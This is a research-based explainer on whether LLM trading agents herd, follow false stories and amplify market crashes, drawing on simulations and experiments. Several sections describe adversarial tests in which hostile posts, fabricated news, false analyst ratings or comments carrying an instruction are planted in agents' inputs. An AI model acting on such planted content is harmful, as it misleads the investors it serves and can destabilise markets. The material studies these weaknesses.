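With the index of 0.66 based on clicks from chatbots, the average correlation is 0.58, so a large crowd counts as 1.7 independent investors. With the index of 0.28 based on business spending, it counts as 2.1. Even if users were spread over a huge number of providers, the crowd would count as only 2.5. These numbers are only an illustration because they come from small models answering quiz questions. But if rival models agree about as much when they read financial news, ChatGPT's exact market share matters much less than what all the models have in common.

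## Do AI agents follow the crowd?

AI agents mostly ignore the crowd when they have clear numerical information of their own, but often follow it when their information is vague. In Federal Reserve experiments, LLM traders herded less than finance professionals. In an experiment on song recommendations, most LLMs followed the crowd more than people had.

### How sensible investors can ignore what they know

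Herding can be rational. In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, described how rational people can end up in an information cascade. *A Bayesian model of information cascades* (2021) explains that in a cascade, a person's action no longer depends on their private information.

Suppose a Tarn share is equally likely to turn out to be worth $100 or nothing, and the price stays at $50. Each investor gets a private tip that is right 70 percent of the time. Investors act in turn and can see earlier trades but not earlier tips.

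1. The first investor's tip is good. The share is worth $70 to her on average, so she buys.
2. The second investor's tip is also good, and he buys too. (A bad tip would have cancelled out hers and left him undecided. Assume that he would then have followed his own tip and sold.)
3. The third investor's tip is bad. She can tell from the two purchases that the first two tips were good. Her bad tip cancels one of them, which leaves one good tip, so the share is still worth $70 to her and she buys.
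4. The fourth investor learns nothing from the third purchase, because the third investor would have bought with either tip. He is in the same position as she was, so he buys, and so does everyone after him.

A thousand investors can therefore buy on the strength of only two tips. The first two tips are both right 49 percent of the time and both wrong 9 percent of the time, so about 16 percent of cascades lead everyone to the wrong decision. If the thousand investors had pooled their tips, they would almost certainly have been right.

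*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) points out that cascades are also fragile, because the people in them are close to indifferent between the two choices. In the Tarn example, one public report of bad news, as reliable as a single tip, would make the next investor follow their own tip again.

Real people follow the crowd less than the theory predicts. *Information Cascades on Arbitrary Topologies* (2016) describes a classic experiment by Anderson and Holt in which players each draw a marble from an urn in private, then take turns announcing a guess about the urn's contents. According to *Learning Through Imitation* (2026), a 2010 meta-study of such experiments found that people followed their own information more often than was best for them.

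The cascade in the example depends on the fixed price. In 1998 Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky analysed a market in which a market maker trades with everyone and raises the price after each purchase. If he knows that every purchase reveals a good tip, two purchases raise the price to $84.48. The third investor, who has a bad tip, still values the share at $70, so she sells, and her sale reveals her tip. No cascade can start, because the price already reflects what the earlier trades revealed.

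Herding can return if the market maker doesn't know whether there is any news. Suppose he thinks each trade has a 14 percent chance of coming from someone with a tip, while the investors know the chance is 95 percent. Two purchases then raise the price to only about $58. The third investor values the share at about $69 despite her bad tip, so she is right to buy.

### The Federal Reserve experiments

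Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino tested both versions of this market on 32 finance professionals in London and published the results in 2009. The participants traded in four groups of eight. The asset was worth 0 or 100 lire, a made-up currency that they could exchange for pounds at three to one. A white signal was good news, a blue signal was bad news, and each was right 70 percent of the time.

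Before each trade, every participant chose what to do after a white signal and what to do after a blue one. A computer then picked one participant to trade. Asking for both choices makes herding easy to detect, because a participant who would buy after either signal, when most earlier trades were purchases, is ignoring their own information to follow the crowd.

Two Federal Reserve economists, Hansen and Lee (2025), repeated the experiment with LLMs in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. Each agent received the instructions, the current price, the list of earlier trades, and its own past choices and reasoning. In a revised version, Hansen and Lee (2026) also estimated how often the professionals had herded, which the 2009 results did not give directly. These are the shares of all decisions,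 with the four models averaged:

| Decision | Professionals, news certain | Agents, news certain | Professionals, news uncertain | Agents, news uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy on good signal, sell on bad | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Follow one signal, don't trade on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Herd | 4.9% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% |
| Trade against the crowd on either signal | 8.9% | 9.4% | 2.4% | 0% |
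| Make the same trade on either signal, with no majority to follow | 5.2% | 0% | 3.4% | 0% |
| Don't trade on either signal | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Do the opposite of both signals | 3.4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

The agents never herded and the professionals seldom did, so their herding rates differed by only 5 or 6 percentage points. The professionals differed more from the agents in how often they refused to trade. The averages also cover models that behaved very differently. When news was certain, Llama 3 followed both signals in 98 percent of decisions and Claude 3.5 in only 37 percent.

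Hansen and Lee call following both signals "rational", but the label fits less well when news is uncertain. In that setting, herding would have been the most profitable choice in 37 percent of the agents' decisions, and the agents never herded in those cases. In one round, earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price was 61.77. Claude 3.7 had a bad signal and calculated a 30 percent chance that the asset was worth 100, so it put the expected value at 30 and concluded that it should sell. With the information from the earlier trades included, the expected value was about 83.

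The same mistake explains why some agents traded against the crowd when news was certain. An agent that ignores earlier trades values the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. Once the price falls below 30, the agent buys after either signal. Two agents bought at a price of 15.52, although the last four trades were all sales.

Hansen and Lee tried to produce herding in several ways. Raising the stakes to £1 million per lira barely changed the results, and neither did telling agents to act like a typical human driven partly by greed and fear. Two changes had a large effect:

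- **Telling agents when herding was the best choice.** With uncertain news, they then herded in 47 percent of decisions. Their expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 lire per trade. But herding was now the best choice in 82 percent of decisions, so they often refused even when the prompt gave them the answer.
- **Making red the good signal and green the bad one.** Herding rose to about 9 percent of decisions, driven by Llama 3. Claude 3.5 did the opposite of its signals every time, while Claude 3.7 was almost unaffected.

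The first change is closer to what a trading firm would want, since a firm would pay for agents that profit from what other traders know. Hansen and Lee simulated 100 periods of trading by such agents. In the typical run, the price reached the true value faster than with ordinary agents. But in a few runs, early wrong signals started a cascade and the price ended up almost 100 lire off, the largest possible error.

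### Recommending songs

An experiment without prices provides evidence of much stronger herding. In the Music Lab study, published in 2006 by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts, people could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download those they liked. Some people saw how often others had downloaded each song. The researchers split this group into eight separate "worlds", each with its own counts, to see whether the same songs would become the most popular in all of them. Different songs came out on top in different worlds because early downloads attracted more downloads.

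Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested 13 LLMs for herding in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. They generated 48 new songs, and each agent chose four titles, read their lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. For each model, 1,440 agents worked without any information about the others. Eight separate groups of 720 agents saw how many recommendations each song had so far, and eight more groups saw the songs sorted by that number.

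The team measured how far the counts pulled recommendations away from independent judgment with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = sum over all songs of [share with counts × log(share with counts / share without counts)]

The divergence is 0 if the counts change nothing. The LLMs' average divergence was about nine times the human figure when songs were in random order, and four times when they were sorted. These ratios exaggerate the difference, because divergence grows faster than the change in shares. For example, if independent agents split evenly between two songs, a 60–40 split has a divergence of 0.020 and a 79–21 split has one of 0.18, which is nine times the divergence for about three times the shift.

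Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, herded much less than other models. The others diverged 2.4 times as much with random order and 3.2 times as much with sorted lists. GPT-5 was close to the human level with sorted lists, while Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, diverged more than eight times as much as people. Models that scored higher on a general test of ability also tended to diverge less.

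In 15 of the 16 human worlds, later downloads matched the songs' independent appeal better than earlier ones did. This match did not consistently improve among the LLMs, and the average change was close to zero when lists were sorted. With sorted lists, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than the song's independent appeal did in all 13 models.

The comparison with people is rough, as Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge. People listened to music and downloaded it, while the LLMs read lyrics and made recommendations. Following the counts was also partly reasonable, because agents otherwise had only the titles of the 48 songs to help them choose which lyrics to read. Herding fell when agents could read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four, though the main differences between models remained.

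Many trading agents face a similar choice. When an agent can read only the ten highest-scoring posts about Tarn, the crowd decides what it reads before it has formed a view. If popular posts then attract more votes from other agents, the first few votes could matter as much as the first 30 recommendations did.

### Adopting a false rating

A single opinion can also sway an LLM. *Fin-Bias* compared how LLMs rated stocks when they were and weren't shown the analyst's rating, and it also tested false ratings. Each of its 8,868 reports opens with a rating of bullish, neutral or bearish. To create the false ratings, the researchers changed this opening but nothing else, so it could contradict the rest of the report.

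To judge the effect, we need to know how often a model would have chosen the false rating anyway. With the rating removed, GPT-5 matched the analyst's real rating in 87.4 percent of reports. It can therefore have matched a different one in at most 12.6 percent. The same subtraction works for the other models:

| Model | Could match the false rating without seeing it | Matched the false rating after seeing it |
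|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | At most 12.6% | 33.5% |
| GPT-4 | At most 10.5% | 48.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | At most 20.5% | 35.9% |
| Mistral 7B | At most 21.2% | 60.4% |
| Gemma 7B | At most 12.4% | 11.5% |

One false sentence changed GPT-5's rating in at least a fifth of cases. It had no apparent effect on Gemma 7B, an older and much smaller model, and *Fin-Bias* found no strong relation between a model's size and its tendency to adopt the false rating.

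This is deference to one supposed expert, which is a little different from following a crowd. It may do little harm to accuracy. Measured against later stock returns, GPT-5 was right 33.0 percent of the time with the analyst's rating and 33.6 percent without it. The real analysts' ratings were right about 33 percent of the time, and a program that always answered "neutral" would have scored 40 percent. But a model that adopts an unsupported rating from a report might also adopt the opinion in a confident opening line on Reddit, and then many agents would make the same mistake.

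### Guessing what the others will do

Investors can also rush to withdraw their money without seeing anyone else do so, if each expects the others to. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, studied this with AI investors in a simulated mutual fund.

The fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 can act. Each of the 30 either redeems a share for $1 now or stays. They all choose at once. To pay out $1, the fund has to sell assets worth $1.25, so every redemption hurts those who stay:

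payoff from staying = 2 × fund strength × (50 − 1.25 × redemptions) / (50 − redemptions)

Suppose the fund's strength is 0.6. An investor who stays gets $1.20 if nobody redeems, $1.00 if 20 others redeem, and $0.79 if all 29 others do. Staying is best if the others stay, and redeeming is best if they all redeem. The best choice depends on the others in this way for any strength between 0.5 and about 0.77. Below that range everyone should redeem, and above it everyone should stay.

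The team compared Q-learning programs with LLM investors. Q-learning programs have no language and learn by trial and error, keeping a running estimate of the reward from each choice. The LLM investors were 30 separate copies of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, each given a description of the game.

The Q-learning programs all redeemed when the fund's strength was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher. But when the fund could default and pay nothing, they learned to redeem even from strong funds. A few bad outcomes lowered their estimate of the value of staying, and after that they rarely stayed often enough to correct it.

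The risk of default barely affected the LLM investors, because they compared average payoffs. In the middle range, some expected the others to stay, some expected them to redeem, and some assumed both were equally likely. All 30 ran on the same model with identical instructions and the randomness setting at zero, so agents that share a model don't necessarily act alike.

The LLM investors became more alike when their information was more realistic, with each getting its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the fund's strength. In the round that the team examined closely, all 30 came to expect the others to redeem below some threshold. When the estimates were very accurate, the investors switched sharply between redeeming and staying at a strength of about 0.57. If agents reason this way, a small piece of bad news about a fund near the threshold could start a run, even if no agent saw another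 redeem.

### Why the experiments disagree

Hansen and Lee also ran their market with a fixed price. The agents still followed their own signals in more than 99 percent of decisions, although herding would have been better in 38 percent of them. The lack of a moving price therefore doesn't seem to explain the stronger herding in the song experiment, where popular songs didn't become more expensive.

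A better explanation is what the agents themselves know. A trader with a 70 percent signal can calculate a value and compare it with the price, but an agent judging a lyric has no formula for whether it is good. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025), which measured how much weight LLMs give to private and public signals, also found that they conform differently depending on how uncertain the information is.

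How other people's choices are displayed probably matters too. Hansen and Lee listed earlier trades in the prompt, but agents mentioned those trades or the market trend when explaining only 10 to 24 percent of their decisions. Hashemi and colleagues put a count beside every title, and DeepSeek-R1 referred to popularity in every reasoning log. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), agents decided whether to share a post after seeing how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. Predictions of how far posts would spread were wrong if they ignored how many accounts each agent followed, even when they included the fraction of those accounts that had shared the post. A test in one setting may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent behaves on a busier forum.

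Model generation can't explain why the Federal Reserve and song experiments had different results, because the models that never herded are mostly older than those that did. Within the song experiment, newer and more capable models seem better at resisting a misleading crowd. They may also be better at identifying when a crowd is worth following. In the market with uncertain news, a model that calculated correctly would herd more than Claude 3.7 did and earn more. None of these experiments tested GPT-6 or Opus 4.8, the models in Robinhood's demonstration.

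A retail agent that reads Reddit seems closer to the song experiment than to the market with white and blue signals, because its information is vague and the posts come with scores. I expect the crowd to influence which stocks such an agent examines more than whether it buys one after comparing the price with an estimate of value, but nobody has tested this directly.

### Acting alike without herding

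In the Federal Reserve experiments, the computer drew each trader's signal separately. If 1,000 agents received separate signals about an asset worth 100, each right 70 percent of the time, about 700 would buy, 300 would sell, and the majority would almost certainly be right. If they all ran on one model and drew the same conclusion from one post, also right 70 percent of the time, all 1,000 would trade in the same direction and would be wrong 30 percent of the time. That is nearly twice the error rate of the cascade in the Tarn example, although no agent has copied another.

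These agents would show no herding on Cipriani and Guarino's test, because each would buy after a good signal and sell after a bad one. Hansen and Lee suggest that agents' reliance on private information could make investors' reactions more varied, but that markets could become more correlated if investors also use AI to interpret the news. Reactions would become more varied only if the agents had different information, and agents that share a model and a feed may have very little private information.

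A moving price can limit the damage if agents compare it with their own estimate of value. When news is certain, one sale lowers the price from 50 to 30, which is what the asset is worth to an agent that has a bad signal and ignores earlier trades. In one round at about that price, all the Claude 3.5 agents stopped selling and chose not to trade after a bad signal. An agent that only labels the kettle post as good or bad news, without estimating what a Tarn share is worth, can't make this comparison and so doesn't have the same reason to stop selling.

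## Can one false or one-sided story crash a market of AI agents?

One false or one-sided story can crash a simulated market if a few hundred agents own the same thinly traded stock and each sells everything within minutes of reading the story. The result depends heavily on what else the agents know. In another simulation, agents with an estimate of fundamental value made prices more accurate, until every comment they read was a claim that the estimate was too high.

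### One agent and a growing share of hostile posts

A false story has to change an agent's forecast before it can move a price. Sua and colleagues measured this step by adding hostile posts about Apple to the social media feed of a trading system. The system had separate agents for social media, news and company accounts, plus a coordinator. It traded Apple stock in a replay of November 2021, and all its agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

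The team raised the hostile share of the posts that the agent read from 15 to 75 percent and compared each run with one that had no planted posts. They also tested a simpler system, in which a single agent read everything. Returns are for the month, in percentage points:

| Hostile share of posts | Shift in social media agent's forecast | Shift in coordinator's forecast | Change in return, full system | Change in return, single agent |
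|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | −0.78 | −0.41 | −0.6 | −5.2 |
| 30% | −1.08 | −0.54 | −3.2 | −5.6 |
| 45% | −1.20 | −0.54 | −3.6 | −5.7 |
| 60% | −1.29 | −0.64 | −4.3 | −6.2 |
| 75% | −1.41 | −0.59 | −4.4 | −5.4 |

When false or one-sided posts made up 15 percent of the total, or one or two in ten, the social media agent shifted more than half as far as it did when they made up 75 percent.

The coordinator's forecast moved only about half as far, because the other two agents had read nothing hostile. Two redesigned versions, in which several coordinators compared the evidence before another made the final decision, lost at most 1.3 percentage points of return. This protection depends on the other sources being free of false claims. In the Emulex hoax of 2000, news services repeated the false claims, so an agent that read the news would have reported them too.

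The returns are weaker evidence than the forecasts. Apple's shares rose by about 10 percent that month, so an agent that became pessimistic and held fewer of them was bound to earn less. In a falling month, the same posts might have saved it money. Planted posts that were positive or negative at random raised the return by 0.9 to 2.3 points. There is no good reason for random posts to help, so differences of that size may be luck.

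The study covered only one stock in one month, so it can't show how often such an attack would work. It also assumed that the hostile posts would rank high enough in a search for the agent to read them. With a different small model, Qwen2.5-7B, one-sided posts again did far more harm than random ones, and the harm was again greatest for the single agent.

*TradeTrap* (2025), which fed trading agents fabricated news and social media signals for a month, also found that the effect depended on the agent's design. An agent that followed a fixed sequence of steps stayed fairly close to its normal path, while a more adaptive agent swung widely.

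### When agents know what a share is worth

Sua and colleagues' agents traded at historical prices, which their orders couldn't change. Ross and colleagues let LLM agents move the price in a simulated market for one share. The other participants were a market maker and "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. After each round, the price followed this rule:

new price = old price + δ × (shares bought − shares sold) / number of traders

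The constant δ sets the price impact and is small in a liquid market. The share's fundamental value started at $100, jumped to $120 in round 33 and dropped to $90 in round 66. In each round, the agents received recent prices, their own cash and share holdings, and a slightly inaccurate estimate of the fundamental value.

With ordinary information, the price tracked the value more closely as LLM agents replaced noise traders. In markets with only LLM agents and the market maker, the average error was $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini had the smallest error because it traded most aggressively, ordering about 1.5 shares for each dollar of difference between price and value, compared with 1.15 for Sonnet.

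For example, suppose δ is 0.1 and the value has just jumped from $100 to $120. Each Gemini agent orders about 30 shares, so the price rises by $3 and the gap between price and value shrinks by 15 percent. After ten rounds at that rate, the gap is about $4. Sonnet's orders close 11.5 percent of the gap per round, which leaves about $6 after ten rounds.

The improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because nobody in the noise-only market knew anything about the value. A price that never moved from $100 would have been wrong by about $10 on average. Any trader who bought below the estimate and sold above it would have done better than that. Real investors also don't receive such an estimate every round.

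Ross and colleagues then added eight comments to what every agent read in each round. When the comments were the usual mixture of good and bad news, every order still moved the price towards the value. In the hostile version, all eight comments said the estimate was 25 to 30 percent too high and told agents to trade on a lower one. The error then grew as LLM agents replaced noise traders, and in markets without noise traders it was five to seven times as large as in a market of only noise traders. Only 42 percent of Sonnet's orders moved the price in the right direction, compared with 54 percent for Haiku and 68 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

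The agents probably did more than believe the commentary. If the price had settled 25 to 30 percent below the value, the average error would have been about $26 to $31. The actual error, five times the noise-only error, was probably at least $50. The agents may have treated the repeated comments as a new reason to sell each round, even after the price had fallen below the false estimate.

This was a very severe test, because every agent read only misleading comments for all 100 rounds and there was no informed trader to buy the underpriced share. The comments also included an instruction, so the experiment partly measured whether agents obey. Ross and colleagues ran each version only three times, and they didn't test one false comment among seven ordinary ones, which would be closer to the kettle post about Tarn. The experiment is good evidence that a shared story can turn helpful agents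 into harmful ones, but it shows little about how large the story has to be.

Its price rule also can't show how many agents it would take to cause a crash. The rule divides orders by the number of traders, so a thousand identical agents move the price no further than ten do.

### Rumours on a simulated forum

In *TwinMarket*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a market in which investors received less uniform information. They used GPT-4o to simulate 100 investors, gave them personalities and trading habits based on users of a Chinese investment site, and let them post on a forum. In one version, they replaced some news with sensational negative rumours and sent these to the best-connected investors.

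The investors exposed to rumours valued assets 27.5 percent lower than the others did, and prices fell sharply. The ratio of sales to purchases doubled from 0.495 to 0.997, which Yang and colleagues describe as panic selling. But this means the investors went from buying about twice as often as they sold to doing both about equally, which is closer to a loss of enthusiasm than to panic.

These agents were also designed to imitate people, including their biases. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how rumours might affect a crowd of small investors than about agents built to trade well.

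### Three models read a false headline

Wang and Saxena ran the most direct test. They measured how three recent models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash) react to false stories, then put hundreds of agents with those reactions into a simulated market. Luna seems to be the predecessor of the model that Robinhood's customers can use for free.

Each model managed 300 shares of a large company and could buy, sell or hold. Wang and Saxena varied the stock, the price change over the last five minutes, and whether the position was new or had already lost 3 percent. In half of the cases, the model also saw an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company. They then replayed four of the hoaxes that had fooled or alarmed real investors. These are the shares of decisions in which each model sold:

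| Story | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsourced report of an investigation | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Fake Emulex press release | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hacked Associated Press tweet | At most 4% | 99% | 96% |
| False Pentagon explosion report | At most 4% | 99% | 90% |
| False Eli Lilly tweet | 0% | 25% | 97% |

When the models sold in response to the investigation report, they sold all or nearly all of their shares. The reaction didn't depend much on the wording. With other kinds of bad company news, and with a prompt that imitated a team of analysts and a cautious risk manager, DeepSeek sold in at least 25 of 27 cases and Luna in at least 20.

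Luna held its shares in 318 of its 324 decisions on the Associated Press tweet and the Pentagon report, and nearly all of these replies mentioned the need for confirmation. But it usually sold on the investigation report, which was just as unconfirmed. Luna may discount unconfirmed stories about dramatic public events more than those about a company's accounts, so its caution in one setting does not reliably predict how it will act in another.

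Some apparent scepticism is only recall of a hoax in the training data, which would not help with a new one. The replayed Associated Press tweet referred to "the President". When Wang and Saxena restored Barack Obama's name, Gemini sold in 28 percent of decisions instead of 96 percent, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the story a hoax.

Selling can be a reasonable response, because most company press releases are genuine and an investor who owns 300 shares can sell them all without moving the price of a large stock. The trouble starts when hundreds of agents make the same decision, as the portfolio insurers did in 1987.

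### How 200 agents crash a market

Wang and Saxena's market trades one share for an hour, in steps of one second. The fundamental value stays at $100, so any large fall is an error. The price depends on three things:

- **Orders.** At first, each share sold lowers the price by $0.0004. This price impact can grow fivefold when the price becomes volatile, because liquidity shrinks.
- **Value traders.** These investors know that the share is worth $100. For every dollar that the price is below this, they buy 80 shares a second.
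- **Noise.** Small random changes of about a cent a second.

Each agent owns 300 shares and decides once every four minutes, the time TradingAgents took at its fastest setting. The agents start at different points in this cycle and trade with the probabilities that Wang and Saxena measured for their model.

The false report of an investigation reaches about 93 percent of the agents ten minutes into the hour. Without agents, the report lowers the price by 0.1 percent. Wang and Saxena define a flash crash as a fall of at least 5 percent. When the agents ran on DeepSeek, the report caused a flash crash in 2 percent of runs with 100 agents, 30 percent with 150 and 92 percent with 200. The rates for the other models were within 8 percentage points of these. Every run with 300 or more agents had a flash crash.

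The agents needed surprisingly few shares. Two hundred agents together own 60,000, but a separate program that sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowered the price by only 2.6 percent. The difference comes from how quickly and evenly the shares are sold.

Value traders buy 80 shares a second for each dollar of the fall, so a steady stream of sales should push the price down until:

fall in dollars = shares sold per second / 80

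| Sellers | Shares sold per second | Fall predicted by the formula | Fall in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program selling 120,000 shares in ten minutes | 200 | $2.50 | 2.6% |
| Program selling 220,000 shares in five minutes | 733 | $9.17 | 9.2% |
| 200 DeepSeek agents after the headline | 233 | $2.92 | At least 5% in 92% of runs |
| 400 DeepSeek agents after the headline | 467 | $5.83 | 9.6% on average |

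The formula is almost exact for the two programs, which sell smoothly. It underestimates the fall caused by the agents, because each agent sells its whole position in one order. Each order lowers the price by 12 cents at first and by up to 60 cents once liquidity has shrunk. With 200 agents, the orders arrive a little over a second apart on average, but several will sometimes arrive almost together. The price can then drop below $95 before value traders have time to buy.

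Results with smaller orders support this explanation. When each agent split its sale into two orders, the crash rate with 200 agents fell from about 90 percent to between 13 and 17 percent, and with four orders it fell to zero. But with 400 agents, every run still crashed. By the formula, about 340 agents who sell everything within four minutes will push the price below $95 even if their sales are spread evenly over that time. Slower or more varied decision cycles would raise that number, since they spread the same shares over more time.

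In a typical run with 400 agents, nothing happened for the four minutes the agents needed to decide. The price then fell to about $91 and recovered within minutes as value traders bought. The agents' owners finished 5.2 percent worse off than if they had kept their shares, and 10.5 percent worse off with 800 agents.

Wang and Saxena also checked that their table of measured probabilities hadn't produced the crash. In a smaller test, Luna made a fresh decision for every agent in the ten minutes after the headline and received the prices resulting from the other agents' sales. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and in all 5 runs with 400.

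### How many real accounts would that take?

The basic simulation represents a thinly traded stock. In markets 2, 5 and 10 times as deep, a crash became almost certain with 600, 1,500 and 3,000 agents respectively. With 400, 1,000 and 2,000 agents, it happened in at most 24 percent of runs, because a larger crowd's orders arrive more evenly.

Wang and Saxena note that 1,500 agents would be about 1 percent of the agentic accounts at Robinhood. But each simulated agent owns $30,000 of the stock, while the average agentic account held about $1,700 in October 2026. It would take about 26,000 average accounts, or about 18 percent of the total, to hold the same $45 million of shares, even if each had its whole balance in that stock.

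In the thinly traded market, the formula gives a threshold of about $10 million of shares, or the holdings of about 6,000 average accounts. To reach it, 4 percent of Robinhood's agentic accounts would have to be invested in the same obscure stock. That seems unlikely today, though a stock that went viral on Reddit could come closer than most. A few wealthy customers or a fund using the same agent could also hold as many shares as thousands of small accounts.

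### True news can cause the same crash

Wang and Saxena tested a case in which the stock's value really fell by 8 percent, so the price should have dropped from $100 to $92. 400 agents pushed it 9.6 to 11.1 percent below $92, and their owners finished 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind investors who had kept their shares.

So agents that sell in unison on a true story won't necessarily correct the price. In the Tarn example, they did because they happened to own about the right number of shares. Wang and Saxena's agents had no estimate of the new value, so they had no reason to stop at $92. The agents in Ross and colleagues' market did have an estimate, and with ordinary commentary their orders always moved the price towards it.

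### A crash that starts without a story

Some agents also sold because the price was falling. Wang and Saxena replaced the headline with each of the two selling programs in the table above. The larger one produces a fall about the size of the Flash Crash of 2010. These are the average deepest falls with 400 agents:

| Start of the fall | No agents | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
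|---|---|---|---|---|
| False headline | 0.1% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| Sale of 120,000 shares | 2.6% | 2.6% | 6.7% | 4.6% |
| Sale of 220,000 shares | 9.2% | 9.2% | 17.3% | 10.8% |

Luna never traded on a price change alone, so it could start a crash but didn't deepen one. DeepSeek often sold after a sharp fall if its position had already lost money, and did so in 89 percent of cases after a 6 percent fall. Gemini tended to buy after a fall if its position was new, but sometimes sold if the position was losing money.

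This is feedback trading, although nobody had given the agents a rule to sell as prices fell. With 300 DeepSeek agents, the smaller sale turned into a flash crash in 94 percent of runs. It took many more Gemini agents to reach a similar rate. The market crashed in 58 percent of runs with 600 Gemini agents and 92 percent with 800.

Faster agents made the large fall worse. When DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four minutes, the average deepest fall grew from 17.3 to 35.9 percent, because the agents sold while the original program was still selling and then reacted to the lower price. LLM agents' slowness limits their part in very rapid crashes, but this protection will weaken as models get faster.

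These results are less certain than those for the headline. Wang and Saxena had only nine answers from each model for each combination of price change, position and headline. When they allowed for chance, the crash rate for the smaller sale ranged from 40 to 100 percent with 300 DeepSeek agents, and from 0 to 100 percent with 800 Gemini agents. The results for the larger sale were steadier with DeepSeek, where 400 agents produced a fall of 15.8 to 18.1 percent. The smaller sale also caused a crash only in a fairly thin market. When the market had twice as many value traders, the average fall with 400 DeepSeek agents was only 2.2 percent.

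### What the simulations leave out

Wang and Saxena's agents couldn't look anything up. Luna's replies included hundreds of requests for confirmation, which a real agent could search for. Sua and colleagues found that other evidence roughly halves the effect of hostile posts on the final forecast. The simulated agents also all owned the same stock from the start and could sell it without asking anyone, unlike many real customers' agents.

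Other simplifications make the simulated market safer than a real one. Its value traders always know that the share is worth $100. After a report of an investigation, real bargain hunters would wonder whether it was true, and some would wait before buying. Market makers might leave too, as many did in 2010. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) describes a simulated market where LLM agents follow different strategies, including market making, and trade through an order book (a list of waiting offers to buy and sell). Unlike a fixed price formula, a market of that kind could show whether buyers withdraw after a false story.

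A market with only one stock may also exaggerate the danger to investors as a whole. In Kohli's simulation of 20 stocks, agents adjust their portfolios within limits and normally hold 5 percent of the market. Five days of false pessimism that reached every agent lowered the index by about 1.2 percent. When the error affected only one AI provider, the index fell 1.05 percent if 80 percent of agents used that provider, 0.67 percent if 40 percent did and 0.19 percent if 10 percent did. Concentration on one model therefore matters a lot when that model is misled, although it made no difference to the falls that risk rules caused in the same simulation.

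In June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, launched a simulation project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) will have LLM agents and rule-based programs manage portfolios under the same conditions, to find out what makes their decisions more or less alike. According to the project's poster, the plan also includes tests under stress and a proof-of-concept report. BIS lists the project as ongoing and has not announced any findings.

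Except on TwinMarket's forum, market moves don't change the stories in these simulations. After the price falls, nobody prompts agents to sell by posting that the company must be in trouble. The company doesn't issue a denial either, though denials helped end several of the real hoaxes.

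## Can agents feed on price moves and posts that they cause?

In simulated markets, AI agents can trade on price moves that they caused themselves, and some models push a share's price to many times its fundamental value this way. Others keep the price almost exactly at fundamental value. The evidence on feedback loops through social media is more limited and comes from a few simulations.

### How a 1 percent fall becomes 10 percent

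The investor George Soros popularised the term reflexivity for a loop in which beliefs move prices and the new prices change the beliefs. In *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987), he argued that prices can also change the facts. For example, a company with a high share price can raise money cheaply by selling new shares, which may make it more valuable. The economist Robert Shiller emphasised stories more. In *Irrational Exuberance* (2000), he described how rising prices make some people rich, news and gossip spread word of their success, and new buyers push prices up again.

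The size of such a loop depends on one number. Suppose Tarn's price falls 1 percent, and each 1 percent fall causes selling that lowers the price by a further g percent. The next round lowers it by g × g percent, and so on:

total fall = 1 + g + g² + g³ + …

Everything after the first 1 percent is g times the whole series, so the total equals 1 + g × total. Solving this gives:

total fall = 1 / (1 − g) percent

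The total fall is 2 percent if g is 0.5 and 10 percent if g is 0.9. If g is 1 or more, each round is at least as large as the one before, and the fall continues until something changes g.

Small changes in g matter most when g is close to 1. Lowering g from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces the total fall only from 2 percent to 1.7, but lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the fall from 10 percent to 5. When g is 0.9, the original 1 percent fall and the next six rounds make up only about half of the total. Agents that react every four minutes, like those in Wang and Saxena's simulation, would take about 24 minutes to complete those six rounds.

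Kohli derives the same formula for AI agents with automatic risk rules. There, g is the product of four things:

g = share of agents with the rule × agents' share of the market × selling after a 1% fall × price impact

Suppose every agent follows the portfolio insurance rule from the 1987 crash example, which sells 2 percent of a fund's shares after a 1 percent fall in prices. If agents own 5 percent of the market, they sell 0.1 percent of all shares. If selling 1 percent of all shares lowers prices by 5 percent, this sale lowers them by 0.5 percent, so g is 0.5. If agents own 9 percent of the market, g is 0.9. At 10 percent, g is 1 and the formula gives no limit to the fall.

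Each extra share sold moves the price less as selling builds up, though. An order four times as large usually moves the price only about twice as far, so loops tend to die out. But liquidity shrinks in volatile markets, which raises g just when prices are falling.

### Laboratory markets disagree about bubbles

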